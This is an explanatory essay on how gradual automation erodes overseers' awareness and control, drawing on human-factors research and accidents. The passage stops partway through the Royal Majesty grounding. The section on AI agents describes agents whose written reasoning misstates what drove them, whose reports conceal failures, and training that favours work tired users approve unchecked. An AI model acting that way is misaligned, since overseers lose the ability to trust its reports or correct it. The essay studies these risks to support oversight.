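# Loss of user awareness and control as automation in decision systems increases gradually

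## What gradual automation changes for the person in charge

A decision system is software that recommends, makes or carries out decisions for which a person or an organisation remains responsible. Examples include aircraft autopilots, programs that score loan applications, and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser). Organisations seldom automate a whole decision at once. They first let the software collect the data, later let it suggest an answer, and eventually let it act. Throughout, an overseer, who is often also the system's everyday user, still has to notice and correct the software's errors.

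Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked since the 1970s how gradual automation affects the person overseeing a system. They worry that overseers stop paying attention to the system, stop understanding it and lose the means to intervene, and that overseers discover this only when harm appears. The early work dealt with undersea vehicles, cockpits and control rooms, and researchers now apply the same concepts to AI agents.

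### One office in five steps

Suppose a town's benefits office decides claims for help with rent, and one clerk is responsible for the decisions. One claimant, a bus driver with two children, qualifies for help. But his employer reported his March wages late, so the tax register shows two months' pay under April, and anyone who reads only the April total will think he earns too much. Before the office bought any software, the clerk asked claimants for their payslips and typed in the figures herself, so she would have seen two payslips with different dates.

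In the first step, the software fetches the claimant's income, rent and household details from official registers and shows them on one screen. The clerk still weighs the case, decides and sends the letter, and there is nothing to undo until she sends it. But she no longer sees the payslips. April's income appears as a single total, and she would have to ask for the documents to learn that it covers two months.

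A year later the software also ranks the options. Below the facts of each case, it lists them in order with their scores: refuse, award a reduced sum, ask for documents, award in full. The clerk can pick any of them just as easily, and she can change her mind until the letter is sent. But every case now reaches her with an answer already ranked first, and the software lists asking for documents as an option, which she used to think of herself.

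In the third step, the form opens with the refusal filled in. The clerk must still act on every decision, either by pressing "confirm" or by typing a reason to overrule the software. Confirming takes a second, but overruling takes several minutes.

Then the office drops the third step's requirement that the clerk confirm each letter before it goes out. Letters now go out at five o'clock on the next working day unless she puts a case on hold. She can open any file and stop any letter, but 80 letters are waiting each day and she also answers the telephone, so she opens only some of the files.

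By the fifth step, the clerk receives a summary every Monday showing 400 decisions, 96 refusals and an average waiting time down to a day and a half. The bus driver's case is one of the 96 refusals. The clerk takes no part in any case unless somebody complains, and she can reopen it only after the letter has arrived, perhaps after the rent has gone unpaid.

### Levels and functions of automation

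The best-known way to describe such a sequence comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In reviewing how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, they arranged the division of work between person and computer on a scale of ten levels. The table uses the shorter wording of the scale from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), with the benefits office example beside it.

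| Level | What the computer does | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Step one |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Step two, in form |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Step two, in effect |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Step three |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Step four |
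| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Step five, for the weekly totals |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Step five, for any single case |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | |

The steps match the scale only loosely in places. A ranked list contains every option, but putting one of them on top comes close to recommending it. Step one is a bigger problem. It is at the bottom of the scale, even though the software has taken over what used to fill most of the clerk's day and the bus driver's case goes wrong at that step.

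*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each function can be automated to a different level. In step one, the office automates acquisition heavily and the other functions hardly at all. Step two adds analysis and part of the deciding, step three automates nearly all of the deciding, and steps four and five automate the acting. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across all four functions.

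A neighbouring office might divide the work the other way round, with the clerk reading the payslips and making the decision, and the software calculating the payments and posting the letters. That office has also automated a good deal, and it gets the bus driver's case right. It is therefore useful to ask which functions a system performs, as well as how high it ranks on a scale of automation. Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected.

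As an AI agent becomes more autonomous, its user has fewer means of control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, whereas a consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs a signature for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs, but the only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which organisations can use to sort their own AI agents by risk, adopts these levels and traces them back to a 1978 scale of automation.

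Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Likewise, in the benefits office, better software may have made step four tempting, but a manager chose that step and could have kept the confirmation while using the same software.

### Awareness, complacency and bias

Levels and functions describe the machine's share of the work. The central concept for describing the person's state is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A clerk with full awareness of the bus driver's case perceives that his April income is twice the usual figure, understands that it contains the late March wages, and anticipates that May will look normal again, so a refusal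 now would deprive him of money he is due. Each level depends on the one before, so when the software merges two payments into one number, the clerk loses the perception she needs to understand the case and anticipate what comes next.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching automation are less able to detect its failure and take over. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) described such operators as "handicapped in their ability to take over manual operations". They concluded from an experiment with a navigation task that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Suppose the link to the tax register breaks on a Wednesday and the software treats missing incomes as zero. In step one, the clerk would probably notice by the second file. In step five, she finds an unusual number of awards in Monday's summary and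 must then work out what failed, which cases it affected and how to judge them by hand, which she has not done for years.

According to slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the operator has to keep track of both the state of the automation and the state of whatever it controls. Their example is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they knew how they wanted to descend but had lost track of how the automation would interpret their instruction.

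Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual risk of error warrants. A clerk who opens one letter in twenty to check the software may be using her time sensibly if it errs once in 100,000 cases, but is complacent if it errs once in fifty. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and admitted in an email to "blowing by exits because I was immersed in emails or calls".

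Automation bias means following automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people discount information that contradicts the machine, and that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for the result. The bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. The clerk makes an error of omission when she misses an unpaid disability supplement because the software didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission when she confirms the bus driver's refusal even though both payslips are in the file. Errors of commission can happen on a large scale without any AI. In the British Post Office scandal, as Kahn and colleagues recount, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people trusted its figures, even though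 it was unlikely that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft.

In step four, a complacent clerk doesn't open the file, while a clerk under automation bias may open it, read the payslips and still let the refusal go out. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treat the two as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Experts are subject to both, so hiring a better clerk may not solve the office's problem.

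Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), blame designers and managers as well as operators for problems with automation. Operators misuse automation when they rely on it too much, and disuse it when they neglect useful automation, commonly because of false alarms. Designers and managers abuse it when they automate functions without regard for human performance, which leaves the operator's role as a by-product. In a benefits office, for example, an employee may end up pressing "confirm" all day, a job nobody designed, because the other tasks were automated.

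### Three kinds of loss

"Losing control" of a decision system can mean at least three things. The clerk may not know what the system is doing, such as treating two months' wages as one month's. She may not notice that it has shaped her own judgement. In step three, she reads the file with "refuse" already in front of her, finds the April total convincing, and would sincerely say that she reached the decision herself. Or she may know about the wages and disagree with the refusal, but be unable to intervene because the letters leave faster than she can stop them.

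*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs four things to reliably reduce risk: causal power (an action that would make a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). The clerk who does not know about the wages lacks epistemic access, and the clerk who cannot stop the letters lacks causal power.

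Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions by default. Step four comes close to this even though the button works. The clerk can hold any letter she likes, but if a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 of the 80 files in an eight-hour day, even with no telephone calls. Her actual control, the ability to change what the system does in time to matter, is limited to those 48 files. Her sense of control, the feeling that she brings about the outcome, may be quite different. Step three could sustain that feeling very well, since she presses the button 80 times a day.

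The software's unnoticed influence on the clerk's judgement is harder to place among the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. They mention a supervisor of autonomous vehicles whose work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. That example fits a bored clerk better than one who is alert, has the payslips on her desk and still leans towards the answer the software put first. The alert clerk lacks knowledge about herself, and asking her whether she feels in charge would not reveal that.

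Distinguishing these losses matters because they need different remedies. The office could give the clerk the knowledge she lacked by showing the date of each wage payment on the screen. It could let her get to more of the letters by lengthening the hold period or hiring a second clerk. Her judgement might still lean the same way after both changes.

### Growing authority and growing error

The word "gradual" is ambiguous in another way. In the example so far, the system's authority grew because each step gave the software a task the clerk used to do. Something similar happens to car owners. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers sometimes learn of new automated features through the written notes in an over-the-air software update, with no exam or certification. The update changes the driver's share of the task at once, whether or not the driver reads the notes.

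Suppose instead that the office stops at step three and stays there for four years. When the supplier installed the software, somebody entered the highest rent the office would accept as reasonable, and nobody has updated it. Rents rise by four per cent a year, so the software makes more errors even though the level of automation stays the same. It wrongly refuses two claims in a hundred at first and twelve in a hundred by the fourth year. The clerk has the same screen and powers as on the first day. She compares each week with the week before and notices no difference.

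Giving software more authority changes who is in a position to catch its errors, while a gradual decline in its performance means there is more to catch. Both can happen at once. An office might give the software more authority because it did well in its first year, even though its performance has since declined. The two changes also need separate evidence. An experiment that compares one group at a low level of automation with another at a high level measures the effect of the level, but not whether reaching it in small steps makes things worse. An experiment in which a system with a fixed level of authority slowly deteriorates tests whether people notice the decline, but provides little evidence about the effects of handing over authority.

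Researchers explain the clerk's loss of awareness and control in three ways. Some blame automation itself, because the more the software does, the less practice and knowledge the clerk has left for the day it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the argument for AI agents as "Oversight degrades the overseer". Others blame poor feedback and argue that a clerk who was properly informed about what the software was doing could cope with a great deal of automation. A third group argues that nobody can watch a mostly reliable system well for long, and that organisations should stop treating constant human watching as their main safeguard. Researchers disagree about whether more automation really leaves people less able to catch failures, whether small increases in automation make them less vigilant, and whether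 they notice when they have lost control. They also disagree about whether showing people more information keeps them aware, and whether taking part in the decision keeps them able to intervene.

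## The view that automation itself pushes people out

Engineers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but rely on those same operators when the automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from chemical plants and flight decks to argue that this is self-defeating, because the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator and the less practice and knowledge that operator has. If Bainbridge was right, even a diligent clerk in a well-run benefits office would lose awareness and control of the decisions, because the software took over the work that had kept her informed.

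### The operator's leftover job

A designer who wants to remove the operator automates everything they know how to automate. The operator is left with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone would do them. The two tasks that usually remain are watching the automation and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong. By step five the benefits clerk has a job like this. She handles complaints and breakdowns, which are the hardest cases, and no longer sees the easy ones that taught her what a normal file looks like. Bainbridge added that designers' errors are a major source of operating problems, so the supposedly unreliable operator also has to cope with the designer's mistakes. Bainbridge had no figures for this because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish.

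Taking over requires skill, and physical skill fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators overshot, corrected, and overshot the other way. Someone who ran the plant by hand for years and then spent years watching a screen may now overshoot like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. People seldom take over by hand unless something has already gone wrong, so operators whose skill has faded must handle situations that require more skill than usual.

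Operators also lose knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge illustrated this by asking readers to think of a school subject they had once passed an exam in and had ignored ever since. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor substitute for practice. She reported some concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that nobody could expect later generations to have those skills. The clerk who used to read payslips might still suspect a late wage payment when she sees a doubled April income, but a successor hired at step five, who has never opened a payslip, has no reason to.

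An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing recently. On manually controlled plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to see how the process was behaving. An operator who must take over within a minute has no time for this and must act on very little information. General training cannot supply this knowledge, which is specific to the plant and the day. Of Bainbridge's points, this one counts most heavily against automation itself, because even a perfectly skilled operator who has not been controlling the process would not know its recent behavior.

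### Watching and checking

Monitoring an automated plant is harder than it looks. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that Mackworth reported in 1950 that even a highly motivated person can effectively monitor a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to log the readings does not solve the problem, since people can copy a number without taking it in.

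The half-hour limit applies when almost nothing happens for long stretches, so it fits a control room at night better than it fits the busy clerk in step four.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak, and an automatic valve keeps the level constant by letting in more water. The gauge shows the correct level while the valve opens wider and wider. The operator learns of the leak only when the valve is fully open and can no longer keep the level from dropping. A person working the valve by hand would have noticed having to keep opening it.

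Bainbridge's most far-reaching point is that an operator who must check a computer's decisions can face "an impossible task". If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person can, weighing more factors and applying more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator's judgement is a doubtful test of those decisions.

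How far this point applies depends on why the organisation automated. The benefits office wanted faster decisions, and a clerk with enough time can still judge the bus driver's claim better than the software did. An operator who must approve settings for a reactor that no person could balance by hand is in a worse position, because extra time would not make the operator's judgement better than the computer's.

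Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators. She also suggested automatic systems that fail obviously, and computers that decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She did not conclude that engineers should stop automating, and she reported evidence on both sides. In one pair of comparisons, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the busy setting of a cockpit simulator. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so get little practice.

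Operators sometimes objected to their new role. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose operators went back to manual control at night unless a manager was there.

### The automation conundrum

In Bainbridge's account, operators lose touch with the system mainly because they do less. Endsley gave reliability a larger role. Her "automation conundrum", set out in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), is that as a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust (able to handle a wider range of conditions), its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

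Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, lists three ways automation pushes people out. People trust the system and monitor it less. The information they receive changes, sometimes because a designer deliberately removed some of it and sometimes by accident. They also process information passively, which Endsley and Kiris had already blamed for the problem in 1995. The system's reliability affects people's awareness mostly through their trust in it, which depends partly on how recently it last failed. A clerk who caught the software in a mistake last week will open more files to check this week than one who last caught a mistake two years ago.

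Endsley illustrated the difficulty with self-driving test cars in California. In 2015, Google's cars drove an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements, occasions when the automation was switched off and the driver took control. By 2017 the figure was 5,596 miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have had to take over about ten times a year at the earlier rate and about twice at the later one. American drivers covered about 490,000 miles per crash, though a disengagement is much less serious than a crash. The figures show an awkward middle stage in which the car still needed a driver but the driver had hardly anything to do.

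Endsley's conundrum concerns how well a driver copes once the automation has failed, so it does not imply that better automation causes more accidents. Suppose a driver has to take over ten times a year and mishandles one takeover in ten, which makes one bad outcome a year. If the software improves until there are only two takeovers a year, but the driver now mishandles four in ten, the total falls to 0.8. If the driver mishandles six in ten, it rises to 1.2. Whether the improvement makes driving safer depends on how fast the driver's performance declines compared with how fast failures become rarer, and the conundrum does not specify either rate.

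Christopher Wickens and colleagues call a related idea the "lumberjack" effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. They hypothesize that as the degree of automation rises, people and machine together perform better in normal operation and the person has less work, but performance is worse when the automation fails. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found some support for this. The implications for designers depend on when performance under failure starts to decline. If it holds steady until the automation is very extensive, a designer can automate a good deal without making failures harder to handle, but if it declines from the start, each added function makes them harder to handle.

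### AI agents and their users

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026. They argue that an agent's user is in one respect worse placed to oversee it than a control-room operator would be, because the user is also trying to get something done. Suppose the benefits clerk asks an agent to clear a backlog of thirty claims by five o'clock. The agent keeps asking for permission to open a register, change a file or send a letter. Each time, she is supposed to judge whether the step is accurate and safe and what might follow from it, but a careful answer delays her work. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

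An agent's overseer also has far more to read than the overseer of an older program, who checked one result, such as a risk score. An agent produces a plan, written reasoning, choices of tools, the inputs to those tools, messages to other software modules and a result, all faster than anyone can review them. Even reading everything would not be enough, because an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, and its reports can conceal failures.

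An agent that drafts a letter or reorganises a database is harder to check than the computer that Bainbridge described. Engineers had completely specified the rules that computer followed, so an expert could at least compare its decisions with the rules afterwards. Nobody has written such rules for the agent, and even a reviewer who has the time that Bainbridge's operator lacked will often have no single correct answer to check against.

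Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, these programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The shortcuts save time and usually do no harm, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error.

The paper's most original claim is that training can favour work that tired users approve without checking closely. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired user might approve a vague plan because it reads well, when an alert user would have rejected it. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans that are easy to skim.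 Users then have even less reason to look closely, and their next approvals are even weaker evidence that the work is good. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever users approve work they haven't scrutinised well.

Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and some links in their wider argument have much more support than others. Some of the support comes from research on chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) documents real conversations with the AI model Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably.

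| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Users approve requests without scrutiny | Reports from users and developers, and approval data from coding agents |
| Users rely on shortcuts | Research on experienced programmers |
| Long use weakens the ability to judge | Early evidence, some of it from other tasks such as essay writing |
| Users like outputs that weaken their judgement | Research on flattering chatbots, and *Who's in Charge?* |
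| Careless approvals enter training as signs of success | Plausible from common training methods, but not measured |
| Training then makes agents harder to scrutinise | Conjecture |

Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which may weaken the loop because fewer careless human approvals reach the training data. Mitchell and colleagues, however, take this trend as a further reason not to count on human feedback to correct an agent's behaviour.

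They reply to several objections, including the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise actions while a plan is already running. They also cite users who report trouble staying attentive, and they argue that agents change too quickly for people to adapt. One study they cite found that efforts to improve models' reasoning also made the models invent or misuse tools more often. The contrast with search engines is a good answer, because experience with reviewing pages does not give anyone more time to review a running plan. The user reports are less helpful, because people in their first years with a new tool would make the same complaints if the difficulty were temporary, as the objection predicts.

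Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who say that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs will solve the problem, and several of their own proposals are tools, such as batching related actions for review. But they point out that an explanation helps only someone who still has the attention and expertise to examine it, and that a wrong explanation can raise trust. Screen design also can't cure the fatigue of a long session, so organisations have to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work unaided.

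These proposals show that the paper's position is milder than its title. It attributes the problem to current ways of building and deploying agents, and presents better ones as likely to help. The remaining objection to automation itself is that people buy agents to free up time, and safeguards use some of that time. If the clerk has to write down her own view before seeing the agent's, open every third file and process Friday's claims by hand, she will probably stay a competent overseer, but the office will save less time. An office under pressure to clear its backlog therefore has a constant reason to drop those safeguards one at a time.

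### A society that no longer needs people

*Who's in Charge?* argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. On this view, if those teams are more efficient but express values that people working alone would not have expressed, important economic and cultural work will drift away from human values, even though a person still approves it.

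Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the fullest version of this argument in 2025, calling it "gradual disempowerment". They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on its citizens' work for taxes, and on their cooperation to carry out its orders, has a reason to keep them reasonably content. They also assume that AI will come to do nearly all of this work, including making decisions, better or more cheaply than people. Competition then pushes organisations to adopt AI, since a company that waits for its managers to deliberate loses business to one that does not. The resulting losses of human influence reinforce each other. People who earn less have less political influence, and a culture full of AI-made material may make handing over more decisions seem natural.

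Each replacement is small and made for a sensible reason. People could lose control without any AI seeking power or anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss. They expect it to be permanent, because people would by then have lost the economic and political means to reverse it.

Suppose a ministry quietly decides that its benefits office should refuse more claims. If 300 clerks process the claims, the ministry has to instruct them, and some will argue, some will interpret the new rule generously, and one may call a newspaper. If software processes them, an official only has to change a threshold. The managers who bought the software wanted shorter waiting times, but they unintentionally removed the clerks' influence as a check on the ministry.

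Bainbridge's operator loses skill and awareness, but the clerks in this argument lose bargaining power, and they could lose it while remaining alert, well informed and excellent at reading payslips. Experiments on attention therefore provide little evidence for the society-wide argument, and keeping individual overseers alert and skilled would not solve the problem it describes.

The main objection is that power would become concentrated in a few people rather than lost by everyone. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson grants that people may no longer earn wages. But some would still own capital, so the income from AI labour would go to human owners, and governments could tax it. Human buyers would still influence which culture succeeds. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about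 to lose control, and are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that if developers solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since a well-aligned system might decide better than people.

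Defenders of the argument reply that formal power can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. Shares protect their owner only while a state enforces property rights, and AI systems that produce most of a culture would also shape what its buyers want. One weakness of the royal comparison is that the monarchy did not lose its power unnoticed. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed. The reply shows that owners and presidents could become figureheads, but not that they would fail to see it coming or fail to resist.

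*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues, more hopefully, that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond as it unfolds. Responding depends on people noticing the problem, and the benefits clerk did not notice her software getting worse over four years. When Davidson tries to make the strongest case for the opposing view, he imagines people who come to prefer AI systems that play down what they are losing, and who treat warnings as attacks on their status.

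Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that speeds it up. People also organise, resist and fight, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could similarly set off conflicts that stop, reverse or redirect the process. The operators who switched their plant to manual at night are a small example of resistance. They could do it because the plant still needed them on the night shift, and strikes work for the same reason. On Kulveit's premises, resistance would therefore have to come early, while employers and governments still depend on people.

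Gradual disempowerment is an argument about a process that nobody has yet measured. Its supporting cases are analogies, such as states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. A direct test would compare institutions that replaced most of their staff with AI to similar ones that kept their staff, and measure which responded better to public complaints.

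## The view that poor feedback, not the amount of automation, is to blame

In Bainbridge's account, operators lose awareness of what a plant is doing because they no longer run it. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), agreed that operators lose this awareness but disputed the cause. He argued that automatic systems work well in normal conditions but give the people in charge too little feedback about what the systems are doing, so those people are unprepared when something goes wrong. If he was right, the benefits office could keep its software at step four or five and the clerk could still catch the bus driver's case, provided the software gave her the right information at the right time.

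### The silent autopilot

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. This would normally have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting for it, which hid the fault from the crew just as the automatic valve hid the leak in Bainbridge's tank example. When the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was badly damaged.

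Norman asked readers to imagine two versions of such a flight. In one, the captain hands control to the autopilot. In the other, the captain hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. A first officer who had to keep pushing the controls further would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason. The captain gives up the same amount of work in both versions but stays informed only in the second, so the amount of work handed over cannot explain the difference.

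Something close to the second version happened to a real crew in a three-engined airliner at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all three engines from one fuel tank when he saw the level in a different tank falling. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it, and that prompted the captain to send him to look at the wing from a cabin window. The captain then noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been compensating so smoothly that neither pilot had noticed.

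Norman also used the example of a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft came in too low on Cape Cod. The first officer told the captain, who didn't answer. The captain rarely answered, and as president of the airline he had just hired the first officer. The first officer did not take over. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead. United Airlines had studied the same danger in a simulator by having captains quietly feign incapacity during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

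The Cape Cod crash shows that a silent human can leave a colleague as badly informed as a silent machine can, but it does not show that automation is harmless when it communicates well. Norman acknowledged that reliance on automatic systems may have weakened pilots' manual skills, and better feedback from an autopilot would not restore them.

### Too clever or not clever enough

Norman thought that the automation of his day had an "intermediate level of intelligence", which was the worst level. It could take over routine flying, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or provide the running commentary that a human colleague gives without being asked. He therefore wanted designers either to make it less intelligent, so that the pilot would hold the wheel and feel it pull to one side, or to make it intelligent enough to detect that it was correcting more than usual and alert the crew.

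Designers understandably leave out this information because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer building a device to keep an aircraft level is finished when the aircraft stays level. The device needs to inform a person only if it might fail or meet a situation it can't handle, and the engineer may not be thinking about either.

Norman acknowledged that better feedback is hard to design. In the engine and fuel cases, the information was already visible in the cockpit, because an autopilot moves the same control wheel that the pilots use. But when Norman took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the accident report. Alarms were a poor substitute because each instrument had its own threshold and buzzer, and together they produced so many unreliable warnings that they caused new difficulties.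 A machine that reported everything would also annoy the crew.

Norman added that any competent programmer could write a monitor for a turning wheel or a falling fuel level, but the next fault would be in some other system. The benefits office would have the same difficulty. After the bus driver's complaint, a programmer could make the software flag any income that doubles after a month with no wages. This would catch the next late wage payment, but not a claimant whose former partner is still registered at her address. Norman wrote of the general problem that "we do not yet know how to do it". AI agents can now comment on their work in plain English, which his autopilots could not, but Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the agents' reports can also conceal failures.

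### Modes that change without a command

Pilots also need to know how an automatic system will respond to their instructions. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this in airliners with a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. Such a system has many modes, settings that determine what it controls and how it responds. Pilots had at least five ways just to change altitude. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) defines mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does.

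A word processor changes mode only when its user does something, but a flight management system can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state. Pilots then have to track changes that nobody has just commanded. Earl Wiener, another researcher on cockpit automation, used to say that the most common questions in such cockpits were what the system is doing, why it is doing that and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added the question of how the crew had got into that mode.

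They gave the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, a routine action. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected earlier, this also switched the system into a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the system maintained the chosen speed by lowering the nose, regardless of the altitude limits programmed for the approach. The pilot probably did not know he was so close to the earlier altitude, so he had no reason to check for a change of mode. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain power.

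Sarter and Woods studied how common such gaps were by having 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours of flying with this kind of automation, and the other six were just completing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did.

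Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, that system keeps driving the engines towards take-off power, so if the pilot only pulls the levers back, they will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Of the four who did, one included it only because he believed it was standard procedure, and did not know its purpose.

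Near the end of the flight, the simulator cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols vanished from the display, and people easily overlook this kind of warning. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

After being surprised by the automation, one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods attribute such surprises to a cycle. A pilot who gets no clear sign of what the automation did cannot correct a wrong idea of how it works, and that wrong idea makes the next indication harder to interpret. Routine flights rarely break the cycle because pilots can get by with the few modes they know well.

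The experiment gives Norman's view only partial support, because every pilot had the same displays. Without a second group using better displays, it can't show how many of the errors they would have prevented. The take-off question also tested what pilots said they would do, and in practice a pilot might notice the levers moving forward under his hand. The amount of automation is also partly to blame, because engineers add modes as they automate more functions in more ways. Sarter and Woods seem to accept this, since they recommend fewer and simpler modes. They also recommend displays of what the system has done and will do next, mode signals that pilots can hear or feel, and regular training in rare situations. In *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter reviewed some twenty years of this research and again named poor feedback and inadequate understanding of the automation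 among the main causes.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The following night it ran aground near the island of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs how a trained crew in clear weather failed to notice the position error for some 34 hours.

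The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from a known starting point, heading and speed. This method does not account for drift caused by wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship towards the shoals.

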